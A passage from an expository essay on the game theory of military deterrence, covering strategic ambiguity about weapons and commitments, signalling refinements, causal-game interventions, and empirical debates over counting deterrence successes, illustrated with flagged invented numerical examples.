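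The unravelling stops because proof of weapons may also change what the big power believes about the small power's intentions. A crazy small power values its weapons in peacetime more than a normal one does, so it gains more from any display that prevents an attack. Under the D1 criterion, the big power therefore attributes an unexpected display to a crazy type. Even some doves would attack a country they believed to be armed and crazy, so a normal small power keeps its weapons hidden.

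Baliga and Sjöström find one equilibrium in which the small power's weapons always become known and another in which they never do. The following example applies their formulas to invented numbers. The small power has a one in ten chance of being crazy. It loses 2 by trying to arm, which succeeds half the time. If attacked, it loses 12 if it is unarmed and 2 if it is armed. The big power's gain from attacking an unarmed country is equally likely to be anything from −2 to 2, and its gain from attacking an armed one is 4 lower. If it leaves an armed country alone, it loses 1 if that country is normal and 5 if it is crazy.

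| | Weapons always known | Weapons never known |
|---|---|---|
| Normal small powers that try to arm | 100% | 33% |
| Small powers that end up armed | 50% | 20% |
| Risk of attack if armed | 0% | 40% |
| Risk of attack if unarmed | 50% | 40% |
| Overall risk of attack | 25% | 40% |
| Normal small power's average payoff | −5.0 | −4.8 |
| Average payoff of a dove | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Average payoff of the keenest attacker | 0.3 | 1.2 |

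When weapons are always known, half of all big powers attack an unarmed country, so every small power tries to arm. Ambiguity gives the unarmed some protection and so makes arming less attractive. Every type of big power prefers ambiguity, despite losing information, because it faces fewer weapons. The small power also gains slightly. But although ambiguity reduces arming, it makes attacks more common, and some of them hit countries that would have been safe if they could have shown their weapons without alarming anyone.

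The result also depends on the cost of arming. If an attempt costs 1 instead of 2, 93% of normal small powers try to arm even under ambiguity, and some opportunists would rather have inspections. Baliga and Sjöström show that the big power can then request inspections with a free message. In the example, the 28% of big powers with middling gains from attacking demand inspections, although they know that every small power will then try to arm. The others send a conciliatory message, after which only about two-thirds of normal small powers try to arm.

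The senders of conciliatory messages include both doves and the 14% of big powers that gain most from attacking. These attackers intend to attack without an inspection and would rather find the small power unarmed. If they send too many of the conciliatory messages, small powers stop believing the messages and the equilibrium breaks down.

### Attacks on a country wrongly thought to be armed

Iraq shows how badly ambiguity can go wrong. Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not at the end of the decade. As Baliga and Sjöström recount, he told his inner circle that the weapons were gone but refused to remove outsiders' doubts, because he thought the truth would encourage his enemies to attack. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to disarm it and found no such weapons.

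An adversary that fears a country's weapons more than it wants to conquer the country will attack when it overestimates the country's strength. An unarmed country that faces only this kind of adversary should show that it is unarmed. It may hesitate if it also faces the more usual kind, which is inclined to attack the weak. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country that faces both the usual kind of adversary and one inclined to strike before the country becomes strong.

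Suppose the first adversary is the one in the L = 3 game, which attacks if it puts the probability that the country is strong below 1/4. The second gains 2 by attacking a strong country and loses 1 by attacking a weak one, so it attacks if it puts that probability above 1/3. If the country proves it is strong, the second adversary attacks, and if it proves it is weak, the first does. Silence deters both only while their estimates stay between 1/4 and 1/3, and a single intelligence report could push them out of that range. In the published model, whether ambiguity is an equilibrium also depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is. Iraq, which had fought Iran for eight years and was under threat from the United States, plausibly faced this dilemma.

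### Hiding strength in order to fight better

A deterrer may also conceal its strength because it expects to need that strength. In Slantchev's model of feigned weakness, the deterrer demands a share of a disputed prize. The adversary either accepts or fights, and it can pay for extra forces before fighting. Extra forces are worth their cost only against a strong deterrer. A strong deterrer must therefore choose its one demand with both the bargaining and a possible war in mind.

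Suppose a strong deterrer would win 90% of wars against an unprepared adversary and 60% against a prepared one, while a weak deterrer would win 20% and 15%. War loses each side the equivalent of 5% of the prize, preparing with extra forces loses the adversary another 10%, and 40% of deterrers are strong. These numbers are illustrative, but the formulas are Slantchev's. In one equilibrium, weak deterrers demand 39% of the prize, while strong ones demand 75% five times in eight and 39% otherwise. The adversary rejects the large demand 88% of the time and prepares before fighting. It rejects the small demand 40% of the time and fights unprepared. A strong deterrer does equally well with either demand, because the small one secures less of the prize if accepted but makes war less likely and easier to win.

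Feints become less common as surprise becomes more valuable. If a strong deterrer could win 95% of wars against an unprepared adversary instead of 90%, it would feign weakness 30% of the time instead of 38%. The adversary has more to fear from being caught unprepared, so it needs less suspicion to arm.

Slantchev uses the model to explain China's secrecy in Korea in 1950, which had puzzled Schelling. In late November, American commanders believed that about 70,000 Chinese soldiers faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops, but more than 300,000 Chinese soldiers had crossed the border. They hid by day. When they had to march in daylight, they were under orders to stand still if an aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who moved.

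If China had deployed openly and failed to stop the American advance, American aircraft could have destroyed its columns before they reached the front. That risk would explain China's secrecy well, though China would have taken the same precautions if it had simply decided to fight. Either way, the secrecy led the American government to badly misjudge the risk of marching north.

Some weapons, including cyber weapons, lose much of their value once an adversary knows about them, because the adversary may find a countermeasure. But a secret weapon cannot deter anyone. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, study the choice between concealing and revealing such weapons in long peacetime rivalries.

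The L = 3 game gives a rough rule for this choice. Suppose that proof of strength gives the adversary a chance m of finding a countermeasure that makes the deterrer weak. Proof is then worth

(1 − m) − m = 1 − 2m

to a strong deterrer, and silence is worth 0, so it should reveal the weapon if m is below one half. With L = 1000 and a prior of one half, silence is already worth 1, so any risk of a countermeasure is a reason to keep the secret.

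Most earlier work held that states have little reason to reveal secret weapons. *Conceal or Reveal?* argues that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated and if the adversary may be unable to counter it. Both conditions reduce what the state could lose by revealing it.

*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) gives a game-theoretic argument for a view long held by computer-security specialists, that hiding how a system works generally makes it less secure than inviting wide scrutiny. A plausible reason that secrecy suits cyber weapons better than defences is that a defence's owner can fix a flaw that outsiders find, whereas revealing the flaw that a weapon exploits lets the adversary fix it.

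### What attacking soldiers know

A deterrer may reveal how many forces it has but hide where they are. *Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence* (Mott, Grimsman and Paarporn, 2026) studies this with a Colonel Blotto game, in which two generals divide their troops between battlefields. The attacking soldiers desert if they think their risk of capture is above some limit. Each defender can capture one attacker, and the attacking general wins a battlefield if at least one soldier gets through.

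Suppose two attackers are sent to different battlefields and both defenders go to the left one. Neither attacker will accept a risk of capture above 40%. If the attackers know how both sides have divided their troops but not where they will each be sent, each puts the risk at 50%, so both desert. If they also know their own posts, only the one bound for the left deserts, and the other gets through unopposed.

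Now suppose there are four attackers, three on the left and one on the right, against two defenders on the left. The soldiers will accept a risk of up to 60%. Without knowing their posts, they again see a 50% risk, so all attack and win both battlefields. If they know their posts, the three on the left see a risk of two-thirds and desert, so the defender keeps that battlefield.

Mott and colleagues prove that letting soldiers learn their posts never helps the defender if the soldiers' limit is below the ratio of defenders to attackers, and never hurts if the limit is at or above that ratio. In the simple game, hiding the details of capability similarly helps if the average risk is enough to deter and hurts if it is not.

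The soldiers might also have to decide earlier, when they know only the odds that each general will choose each allocation. No order of events is always best for the defender. When the limit is between one half and two-thirds, having the soldiers decide on the odds alone helps the defender if each side has two soldiers but hurts it if each side has three. The model applies only indirectly to deterrence between governments, because the people being deterred are soldiers under orders, and their general attacks regardless.

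### Keeping the freedom to back down

The reasons above are for concealing capability. A government may also stay vague about how it would respond, for the simpler reason that this leaves it a choice. Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any, partly because leaders rarely made threats clear enough to bind them. They cite a study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found no threat that committed a government to anything new. Warnings of unspecified "grave consequences" were much more common than threats of particular military action.

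A vague threat lets a leader back down in several ways. The leader can argue that the threat did not cover what the adversary did, that a minor gesture such as an Olympic boycott fulfilled it, or that retaliation will come later. Leaders also use threats to find out how much risk the other side will accept. Snyder and Borghard argue that unnecessary wars would be far more frequent if leaders committed themselves before they knew this.

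A vague threat gives a leader less leverage, because the adversary can also see that the leader might escape the penalty for backing down. In the first example from Sawada and colleagues, a penalty of about 0.53 was enough to stop bluffing. If a vague threat let the leader escape the penalty half the time, the penalty would have to be about 1.06 to have the same effect.

Vagueness need not make a government look weak. Leaders who issued clear ultimatums were almost always resolved to fight, but resolved leaders often made vague threats too. An adversary therefore learns less from a vague threat than the unravelling argument suggests.

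Vague threats differ from threats that keep changing, although both are called ambiguity. Foreign Affairs' *The Ambiguity Spiral in Iran* (2026) describes how President Donald Trump threatened to destroy Iranian civilisation and then promptly signed a ceasefire. He also suggested seizing Kharg Island, the hub of Iran's oil industry, and quickly dropped the idea. A leader who warns of unspecified consequences can stay consistent while doing very little, but one who names a target and then drops the idea gives the adversary a reason to discount the next threat.

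### Doubt among allies

An ally also hears the deterrer's message, and may need to hear something different from what the adversary hears. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* models a great power deciding whether to protect a smaller partner, with the United States, Taiwan and China as its example. A US promise of neutrality would invite a Chinese attack, while a promise of protection might lead Taiwan to spend less on its own defence.

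In the model, the strategy that deters best is ambiguous in a technical sense named after Daniel Ellsberg, meaning that the other players do not know the odds. Suppose they know only that the chance of American help for Taiwan is between 20% and 80%. If each prepares for the worst, China plans on 80% and Taiwan on 20%. No known probability could make both this cautious, because both would plan on the same number, and a higher one would make Taiwan less careful while a lower one would embolden China.

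The argument's weak point is its assumption that both sides prepare for the worst. An optimistic Chinese leadership would plan on a 20% chance of American intervention and an optimistic Taiwanese one on 80%, which would leave Taiwan poorly armed against an adversary that did not expect American resistance.

Britain's position in July 1914 is the best-known warning against vagueness. Benson recounts in *Constructing International Security* that the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, would neither promise Germany that Britain would stay neutral nor give France and Russia a guarantee beyond their existing loose understanding. Many people have blamed this vagueness for the war. It let Germany hope that Britain would stay out, and it left France and Russia unsure that Britain would come in. But a firm guarantee might also have done harm, if it had made France and Russia less willing to compromise.

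Some governments deliberately choose looser ties of this kind. Niou and Zeigler (2024), in *Entente versus Alliance*, model them as a collective action problem among states facing a common threat. *Explaining Ambiguity in Alliance* (2026) uses data on security relationships to test whether a treaty's vagueness depends on how well the stronger partner can screen the weaker one.

A government can also be clear about some attacks and vague about others. The Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan* raises the possibility of combining a firm American red line against invasion with ambiguity about a blockade or smaller acts of pressure. This would make China less likely to misjudge the American response to an invasion, while leaving the United States free to adjust its response to lesser attacks. But a firm promise about invasion would also draw attention to the lack of one about a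 blockade, and China might conclude that a blockade was safer.

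## What forcing the message reveals

Suppose a deterrer's allies dislike its vagueness and make it threaten explicitly, whatever its capability. Past disputes may be a poor guide to whether it will then be attacked. If strong deterrers threaten explicitly more often than weak ones, a low rate of attack after explicit threats could come from the threats or from the deterrers' strength. Forcing the message separates the two explanations because the threat no longer depends on capability.

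### Observing a threat and forcing one

Vonk and colleagues draw the problem as a graph whose three points are capability, message and attack. An arrow runs from capability to message, because strong and weak deterrers may choose their words differently. Another runs from message to attack, because a threat may dissuade the adversary. A third runs directly from capability to attack, because the adversary may learn the deterrer's strength in some other way. When allies dictate the message, the arrow from capability to message disappears and the other two remain.

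The 100 deterrers from the earlier example of Bayes's rule show what difference this makes. Of the 30 strong ones, 27 threaten explicitly, and so do 21 of the 70 weak ones. Suppose the adversary attacks at these invented rates:

| | After an explicit threat | After a vague statement |
|---|---|---|
| Strong deterrer | 10% | 20% |
| Weak deterrer | 50% | 60% |

An explicit threat lowers the risk of attack by 10 percentage points for both strong and weak deterrers. But when deterrers choose their own message, the adversary attacks 27.5% of those who threaten and 58% of those who stay vague, a gap of about 30 points. Most of this gap arises because more than half of those who threaten are strong, while nearly all of those who stay vague are weak. The adversary would attack 38 of the 100 deterrers if allies made them all threaten and 48 if allies made them all stay vague, so forcing the message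 reveals the true difference of 10 points.

Both calculations average the attack rates of strong and weak deterrers, but they weight them differently. With c standing for capability,

P(attack | explicit) = Σ P(attack | explicit, c) × P(c | explicit),

P(attack | do(explicit)) = Σ P(attack | explicit, c) × P(c).

The calculation for an observed threat uses the share of strong deterrers among those who chose to threaten, while the calculation for a forced threat uses their share among all deterrers. The notation "do", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks a value imposed from outside.

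### Causal games

The table holds the adversary's attack rates fixed, but in a game the adversary chooses them, and it might choose differently if it knew the message was forced. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides a framework that can handle this. Its causal game is a graph without loops, with three kinds of variable. Chance variables, such as capability, and payoffs have fixed probabilities given the variables with arrows into them. Decisions, such as the message and the attack, have no probabilities until the players choose their strategies. An arrow into a decision shows what the player knows when making it, so hiding capability from the adversary means deleting the arrow from capability to attack.

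Once the players have chosen strategies, each variable has a probability distribution given its direct causes. The graph counts as a causal game only if it correctly predicts the result of every intervention, whatever strategies the players choose. The simplest intervention, do(X = x), sets X to x. It removes the arrows into X and leaves the rules for all other variables unchanged.

Hammond and colleagues distinguish two kinds of intervention by when they occur. A post-policy intervention comes after the players have fixed their strategies, so nobody adapts to it. To find its effect, one solves the game and then changes the message. Players know about a pre-policy intervention when they choose their strategies, so one changes the game before solving it. The distinction depends on what the players know, not on the order of moves within the game.

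Hammond and colleagues represent both kinds of intervention in one graph by adding a variable behind each decision for the strategy that produces it. Arrows between these variables show whose strategy depends on whose. Intervening on the message alone leaves the strategies unchanged, but intervening on the deterrer's strategy can also change the adversary's.

### Forcing a threat when the adversary sees capability

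In the equilibrium that Vonk and colleagues chose for their game, only strong deterrers threaten explicitly, so a deterrer's expected payoff given an explicit threat is 1. If allies force an explicit threat on everyone, the expected payoff is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

The average payoff was 0 before the allies stepped in and is still 0 afterwards. Forcing everyone to stay vague would also give 0. No individual deterrer's payoff changes in any of these cases, so the message has no effect in this equilibrium. Vonk and colleagues present the allies' involvement as a post-policy intervention and write that the payoff "becomes" 0, which could wrongly suggest that the allies did harm.

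Forcing capability instead determines the payoff, which is 1 for a deterrer made strong and −1 for one made weak, whichever message it sends. The difference in payoff between explicit and vague deterrers therefore comes entirely from their capability. Telling the adversary that the messages were forced would make no difference, because it would still see whom it was facing.

A forced message can also trigger a plan that the adversary never carries out in equilibrium. In one of the equilibria that subgame perfection rules out, all deterrers stay vague, and the adversary plans to attack any that makes an explicit threat, even a strong one. An explicit threat forced in secret would trigger that attack, giving strong deterrers a payoff of 0 and weak ones −1, for an average of −0.5. This harm would arise only because of a plan that the adversary would regret carrying out.

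### Forcing a costly threat when capability is hidden

The message matters more when the adversary has no other evidence about the deterrer. In the L = 3 game with hidden capability, 20% of deterrers are strong. An explicit threat now has to include the weapon demonstration from the discussion of costly signals, which lowers a strong deterrer's payoff by 0.5 and a weak one's by 2.5.

In the separating equilibrium, only strong deterrers threaten, and the adversary attacks the 80% of deterrers that are weak. A weak deterrer that threatened would avoid attack but get 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, less than the −1 it gets by staying vague.

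Suppose that allies force every deterrer to threaten and the adversary doesn't know it, which is a post-policy intervention. The adversary still believes that only strong deterrers threaten, so it attacks nobody.

If the adversary knows about the forcing when it chooses its strategy, the intervention is pre-policy. A threat then carries no information, so the adversary's estimate stays at 0.2. This is below its attack cut-off of 0.25, so it attacks everybody.

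| | Share of deterrers attacked | Strong type's payoff | Weak type's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 80% | 0.5 | −1 | −0.7 |
| Explicit threat forced, adversary unaware | 0% | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| Explicit threat forced, adversary aware | 100% | −0.5 | −3.5 | −2.9 |
| Vague statement forced, adversary aware or unaware | 100% | 0 | −1 | −0.8 |

The adversary never attacks a deterrer that threatens and always attacks one that is vague, whether the deterrer chose the message or was secretly forced to send it. Observing a message and forcing it give the same attack rates here because capability can affect the adversary's decision only through the message.

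The payoffs do differ, because capability still affects them directly. Deterrers that choose to threaten get 0.5, but the average when everyone is secretly forced to threaten is −1.1. The forced threats stop every attack but leave weak deterrers worse off, because faking the demonstration lowers their payoff by 2.5 and escaping an attack raises it by only 2. Allies who cared only about preventing attacks would consider the policy a success, though most of the deterrers would want it to end.

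When a weak deterrer is secretly forced to threaten, the threat can still prevent an attack. It works because the adversary takes it as evidence of a choice that only a strong deterrer would make. When the adversary knows that every deterrer has to threaten, it attacks 100% of the time, whether the message is explicit or vague.

The secret would also be hard to keep for long. If an adversary expects one deterrer in five to threaten, it would meet five threats in a row by chance only once in 3,125 times. After such a run it would probably begin to suspect something, even if it had attacked none of the five and so never discovered that they were weak.

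In an intermediate case, the adversary knows that allies force some deterrers to threaten but cannot tell which ones. Suppose the allies pick 70 out of 100 at random, of whom 14 are strong and 56 are weak. The other 6 strong deterrers threaten voluntarily, and the other 24 weak ones stay vague. A deterrer that threatens is strong with probability 20/76, or about 0.26, just above the 0.25 needed to prevent an attack. The adversary therefore attacks only the 24 vague deterrers, even though it knows the policy. If allies forced threats on more than 75% of deterrers, the probability would fall below 0.25 and the adversary would attack everyone. Like a signalling rule fixed in advance, the policy works by mixing as many weak deterrers with the strong ones as possible without prompting the adversary to attack those that threaten.

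When more deterrers are strong, an intervention that the adversary knows about can protect everyone. If 30% are strong, attacking a deterrer of unknown type is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 to the adversary, so it attacks nobody once it knows that messages carry no information. Allies could prevent attacks by forcing every deterrer to threaten, but a ban on threats that the adversary knows about would also prevent them, without the losses from demonstrations. The ban would raise deterrers' average payoff from −0.55 in the separating equilibrium to 1.

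### When the answer depends on the equilibrium

The game with 20% strong deterrers has one other equilibrium, in which every deterrer stays vague and the adversary attacks them all. The adversary would also attack a deterrer that threatened, because it would not take the threat as a sign of strength. A strong deterrer gets 0 by staying vague and would get −0.5 by threatening, so it has no reason to threaten. If allies secretly force explicit threats in this equilibrium, the adversary still attacks all deterrers. The same intervention reduced attacks to zero in the game's separating equilibrium.

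The intuitive criterion, introduced in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (Cho and Kreps, 1987), rules out the vague equilibrium. A threat that prevented an attack would raise a strong deterrer's payoff from 0 to 0.5 but lower a weak one's from −1 to −1.5. The adversary should therefore conclude that a deterrer that threatens is strong, and not attack. Strong deterrers would then start to threaten, and the vague equilibrium would no longer hold. Only the separating equilibrium remains, so forcing threats has a definite effect.

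The best-known illustration of the criterion is a small deterrence game. In Ray's (2006) version, from *Refinements of Sequential Equilibrium*, a man is surly with probability 0.9 and a wimp otherwise. He has beer or quiche for breakfast, and an opponent who sees his choice decides whether to challenge him to a duel. The opponent wants to fight only a wimp. Surly men prefer beer and wimps prefer quiche. Both types value their preferred breakfast at 1 and avoiding the duel at 2.

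In one equilibrium, everybody has beer and nobody fights. In another, everybody has quiche, because the opponent would suspect a beer drinker of being a wimp and challenge him at least half the time. Secretly serving beer to everyone would therefore cause duels in the second equilibrium but change nothing in the first. The criterion removes the quiche equilibrium because a wimp already gets the maximum payoff of 3 there and could only lose by ordering beer, while a surly man could go from 2 to 3. The opponent should therefore infer that a beer drinker is surly.

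The criterion is less helpful when 30% of deterrers are strong. In one equilibrium, every deterrer stays vague and gets 1, and the adversary attacks nobody. A threat could give a strong deterrer at most 0.5 and a weak one at most −1.5, so neither type could gain by making one. Ray explains that the criterion then puts no limit on what the adversary may believe after a threat, because only a mistake could account for it. A secretly forced threat is a message that neither type would have chosen, so the theory does not predict whether the adversary would attack or hold back.

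The separating equilibrium also survives the test at 30%, and in that equilibrium a secretly forced threat would prevent every attack. Choosing between the two equilibria requires comparing them as wholes. Cho and Kreps admitted that their criterion was "not completely intuitive", and Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, recounts the economist Joseph Stiglitz's objection to it. If a new message comes to mean that the sender is strong, the old one must come to mean that the sender is weak, but the criterion changes only the first meaning. In a two-type version of Spence's job-market model, it therefore picks the equilibrium in which able workers pay for an education to set themselves apart, even if less able workers are so rare that everyone would be better off if nobody did.

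Under Zeng's own test, persuasiveness, one equilibrium can challenge another if the senders of some message would prefer the challenger, or would come to prefer it once others had switched. For the costly threat, the test selects the separating equilibrium when 20% of deterrers are strong, because strong deterrers gain by it and weak ones lose nothing. At 30%, it selects the equilibrium in which everyone stays vague, because both types prefer it, but that equilibrium leaves the adversary's response to a forced threat undetermined.

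### A degree that nobody chose

Hammond and colleagues illustrate their two kinds of intervention with a version of Spence's model. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. The firm's hiring system has information about the worker's education but not their temperament. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and going to university lowers the worker's payoff by 1 if they are hard-working and by 2 if they are lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

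This game has three kinds of equilibrium:

- Nobody goes to university and the firm hires everybody, so workers get 5. Since the firm never meets a graduate, it could plan to hire one with any probability.
- Half of the hard workers go to university and nobody else does. The firm hires all graduates and 80% of the others, and workers get 4 on average.
- Everybody goes to university and the firm hires them all. Workers get 3.5 on average, and the firm would hire a non-graduate at most 60% of the time.

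Among workers who are seen to have gone to university, the average payoff is 4 if half of the hard workers go and 3.5 if everybody goes. The equilibrium in which nobody goes is excluded because it has no graduates to observe.

Now suppose that somebody forces the worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge. In the two equilibria with graduates, the firm hires the worker, whose average payoff is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. The 4 falls to 3.5 because lazy workers now have to study too. In the equilibrium without graduates, the worker gets 5q − 1.5, where q is the probability that the firm would hire a graduate. That could be anything from −1.5 to 3.5. (Hammond and colleagues print only these two end points, but their equilibrium allows every value of q between 0 and 1.)

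The pre-policy example is a lottery that sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament. The firm knows about the lottery, so it learns nothing about temperament from a degree. Hiring a worker of unknown temperament is worth 0.5 to the firm and rejecting one is worth −0.5, so it hires everybody. Workers get 5 minus an average of 0.75 for university, which leaves an average of 4.25.

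The lottery makes a degree uninformative, just as known forcing makes a threat uninformative. This does workers no harm because the firm is willing to hire a worker it knows nothing about. In the costly-threat game with 20% strong deterrers, it does deterrers serious harm because the adversary is willing to attack a deterrer it knows nothing about. Whether a known intervention protects or harms the senders depends on what the receiver does when it has no information about them.

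People who adapt to a rule can also defeat its purpose. Hammond and colleagues model a proposal by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers from charging existing customers more than new ones. In the model, two insurers compete for customers, 28% of whom never switch. Before the ban, new customers pay £206 and renewing customers pay £244. The insurers know about the ban and choose new prices of £288 and £250, because they earn more from customers who never leave than they would by competing for the rest. The average customer is about £29 worse off. If each insurer had instead charged everyone one of the two old prices, no customer would have paid more than £244. When the model also removes the £38 burden of switching, both insurers charge £224 and customers gain £20.

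### When only some players know

An intervention may be visible to one player and hidden from another. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend the framework to such cases. For instance, a worker may have a second job offer that the firm does not know about, while the firm has new hiring quotas that it has not disclosed. They prove that one can always order the interventions so that each player's view of the game matches some point in the sequence. At each point, the players who will see no further changes fix their strategies. The remaining interventions then take place, and the other players respond to those they can see.

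Adversaries could also differ in whether they know that threats are forced. Suppose that allies force every deterrer in the costly game to threaten explicitly, and that a share k of adversaries finds out. If the others suspect nothing, only the adversaries who found out attack, so the attack rate is k. Without forcing, the rate was 80%, so the policy reduces attacks as long as k is below 80%. A public complaint by one reluctant deterrer could push k above that level.

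Mishra and colleagues point out that when the worker has to go to university and the firm knows it, the firm no longer has any reason to consider the worker's strategy. Similarly, in the costly-threat game, an adversary that knows the message was forced doesn't have to judge when a deterrer would choose to threaten. It needs only the prior and its own gains and losses.

A well-meant change can backfire when only some players know about it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners each do better by betraying the other, although both would serve less time if neither did. Mishra and colleagues imagine telling only one of them, Alice, that both will go free if both stay silent. Bob doesn't know about the offer, so he still betrays her. Alice now sees a second equilibrium, in which both stay silent. If she chooses between silence and betrayal by tossing a coin, the prisoners serve an average of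 4.5 years in total, compared with 4 before the offer.

The example works only if Alice does not realise that Bob is uninformed, since otherwise she would expect him to betray her. A full analysis would therefore need to include what each player believes about the other's beliefs. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) models such beliefs and allows the players to disagree about which game they are in. For example, a deterrer might think its capability is hidden when the adversary can see it. The players' behaviour then need not be an equilibrium of the game as either of them understands it, which makes the effect of forcing a message harder to predict.

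### Forcing the response instead of the message

Commitment, Schelling's remedy for threats a deterrer would rather not carry out, is also an intervention in this framework. It fixes a player's strategy before the game begins. Mishra and colleagues use a game where a leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | Leader 2, follower 1 | Leader 4, follower 0 |
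| Leader plays bottom | Leader 1, follower 0 | Leader 3, follower 2 |

The leader does better with top whatever the follower does, so without commitment the follower plays left and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to bottom and the follower knows it, the follower switches to right and the leader gets 3. The leader can do even better by committing to play top two-thirds of the time, the highest frequency at which the follower still plays right, for an average payoff of about 3.67.

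If the follower does not know that the leader has committed to bottom, it still plays left, and the leader gets 1. The leader gets 2 without a commitment, so a secret commitment leaves it worse off. (Mishra and colleagues give 2 for the secret commitment, but that is the payoff without one.)

The two-step deterrence game at the start shows the same pattern. The deterrer that would rather concede gets −4, because the adversary attacks and the deterrer concedes. Suppose its allies take over the decision and make retaliation certain. If the adversary knows this, it stays out and the deterrer gets 0. Otherwise, the adversary attacks and the deterrer has to retaliate, so it gets −8.

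Secrecy therefore has opposite effects on a forced message and a forced response. In the costly-threat game, a forced message prevents attacks only while the adversary believes that the deterrer chose it, whereas a forced response prevents them only if the adversary knows that the deterrer has no choice.

### When capability responds to the intervention

All the calculations about forced messages have kept the share of strong deterrers fixed. In the graph, capability comes before the message and no arrow leads back, so forcing the message cannot change that share. But where deterrers choose their capability, one that knows it will have to threaten may choose a different capability.

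Suppose weak deterrers in the costly-threat game can become strong by spending 1.8 before they send a message. They don't do this in the separating equilibrium, because they would get 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3 instead of −1. The share of strong deterrers therefore stays at 20%.

Now allies announce that every deterrer will have to threaten. When capability was fixed, this led the adversary to attack all of them. But if a weak deterrer can arm, it saves 2 on the demonstration, since a fake one lowers its payoff by 2.5 and a real one by 0.5. This saving alone exceeds the 1.8 it spends on arming, so every weak deterrer arms. The adversary knows this and attacks nobody. Allowing deterrers to arm lowers the predicted attack rate from 100% to zero, but those that started out weak get −1.3, down from −1 before the announcement.

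If the allies paid for the demonstrations, the saving would disappear and so would this reason to arm. The adversary would learn nothing from the messages, so a deterrer would arm only to suffer less from an attack. That benefit is worth at most 1, less than the price of 1.8, so weak deterrers would stay weak and the adversary would attack everybody. The effect of the forced message therefore depends on who pays for it, although this does not affect the attack rate when capability is fixed.

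Much of the formal work on war treats arming as a choice. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models countries that first choose how heavily to arm and then whether to fight. Unless the cost of war is very high or very low, every equilibrium includes some countries that arm to attack, some that arm to deter and some that do neither, and war is possible but not certain in any given period.

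An intervention that helps when capability is fixed can even do harm once countries adjust their capability in response. In *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) find that peace talks without a mediator have this effect. For a given distribution of military strength, the talks make peace more likely. But they also make disputes less dangerous to enter, which encourages countries to arm, and the overall result is more war. A suitable form of mediation avoids this problem by keeping arming to a minimum as well as settling disputes.

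The right calculation depends largely on how much time the deterrer has. Allies who demand an explicit threat during a crisis can take the deterrer's forces as given, because it cannot build new ones in a few days. If they make the demand a standing policy, the deterrer can rearm or disarm in response, and the effect of a single forced threat may be a poor guide to the effect of the policy.

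## What records and experiments show

Suppose one country threatens another with a nuclear strike if the other attacks, and no attack follows. The threat may have worked, or the other country may never have planned an attack. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, use a case like this to explain why successful deterrence is so hard to study. Unlike a failed threat, which is followed by an attack, a successful one leaves no event for historians to count.

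Political scientists who counted deterrence successes reached very different totals. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected 58 crises in which one state threatened another and a third state threatened to defend the target. They judged that the defending state's threat had succeeded in 34 of them, or 59%. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed most of the same cases, accepted only 10 as real tests of deterrence, and found at most two successes.

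Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, points out that Huth and Russett agreed with Lebow and Stein on the definition of success but disagreed about how to tell whether a state meant to attack. Huth and Russett relied on threatening statements and troop movements, while Lebow and Stein wanted documents and other historical evidence of intent. Lebow and Stein dropped the Turkish crisis of 1947 because they found no evidence that the Soviets were planning an attack, and Iraq's 1961 threat to Kuwait because it was probably a bluff. The one clear success they accepted was in 1964, when the United States threatened Turkey over Cyprus with the suspension of economic aid rather than military force.

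### Why credible threats can seem to fail

Lebow and Stein blamed the failures on psychology, arguing that leaders with a strong motive to attack ignore the other side's threats or react violently to them. Fearon's explanation allows leaders to be rational. He separates general deterrence, which keeps an adversary from making a challenge, from immediate deterrence, which stops an adversary that has already made one. Lists of crises contain only attempts at immediate deterrence.

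His argument runs as follows:

1. A leader who challenges another state and then backs down suffers for it at home, so making a challenge is risky.
2. If adversaries expect the deterrer to resist, opportunists looking for a cheap gain stay out. Only adversaries that care enough to accept a risk of war make a challenge.
3. The deterrer can work this out. Since a bluff is unlikely to stop such an adversary, a deterrer that threatens to fight probably means it.
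4. The adversary took the likelihood of resistance into account before it made the challenge, so even a believable threat often fails.
5. If adversaries expect no resistance, opportunists make challenges too. The deterrer then has more reason to bluff, and its threat is less believable but more likely to work.

This invented example compares 100 deterrers whose adversaries expect them to resist with 100 whose adversaries do not. Each deterrer faces one adversary. In each group, 20 adversaries are determined and 80 are opportunists.

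| | Resistance expected | Resistance not expected |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries that make a challenge | 20 | 100 |
| Adversaries that back down after a threat | 5 | 80 |
| Adversaries that attack | 15 | 20 |
| Success rate of threats in recorded crises | 25% | 80% |
| Share of all deterrers that escape attack | 85% | 80% |

The more credible deterrers suffer fewer attacks, but their threats appear to fail three times out of four. The 80 opportunists who stayed out never caused a crisis, so their restraint is not counted as a success for the deterrers.

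By the same logic, an alliance that discourages challenges should be associated with more failures among the crises that still occur. In any one crisis, a more credible threat should still be more likely to work, and Fearon does not argue that credibility causes threats to fail.

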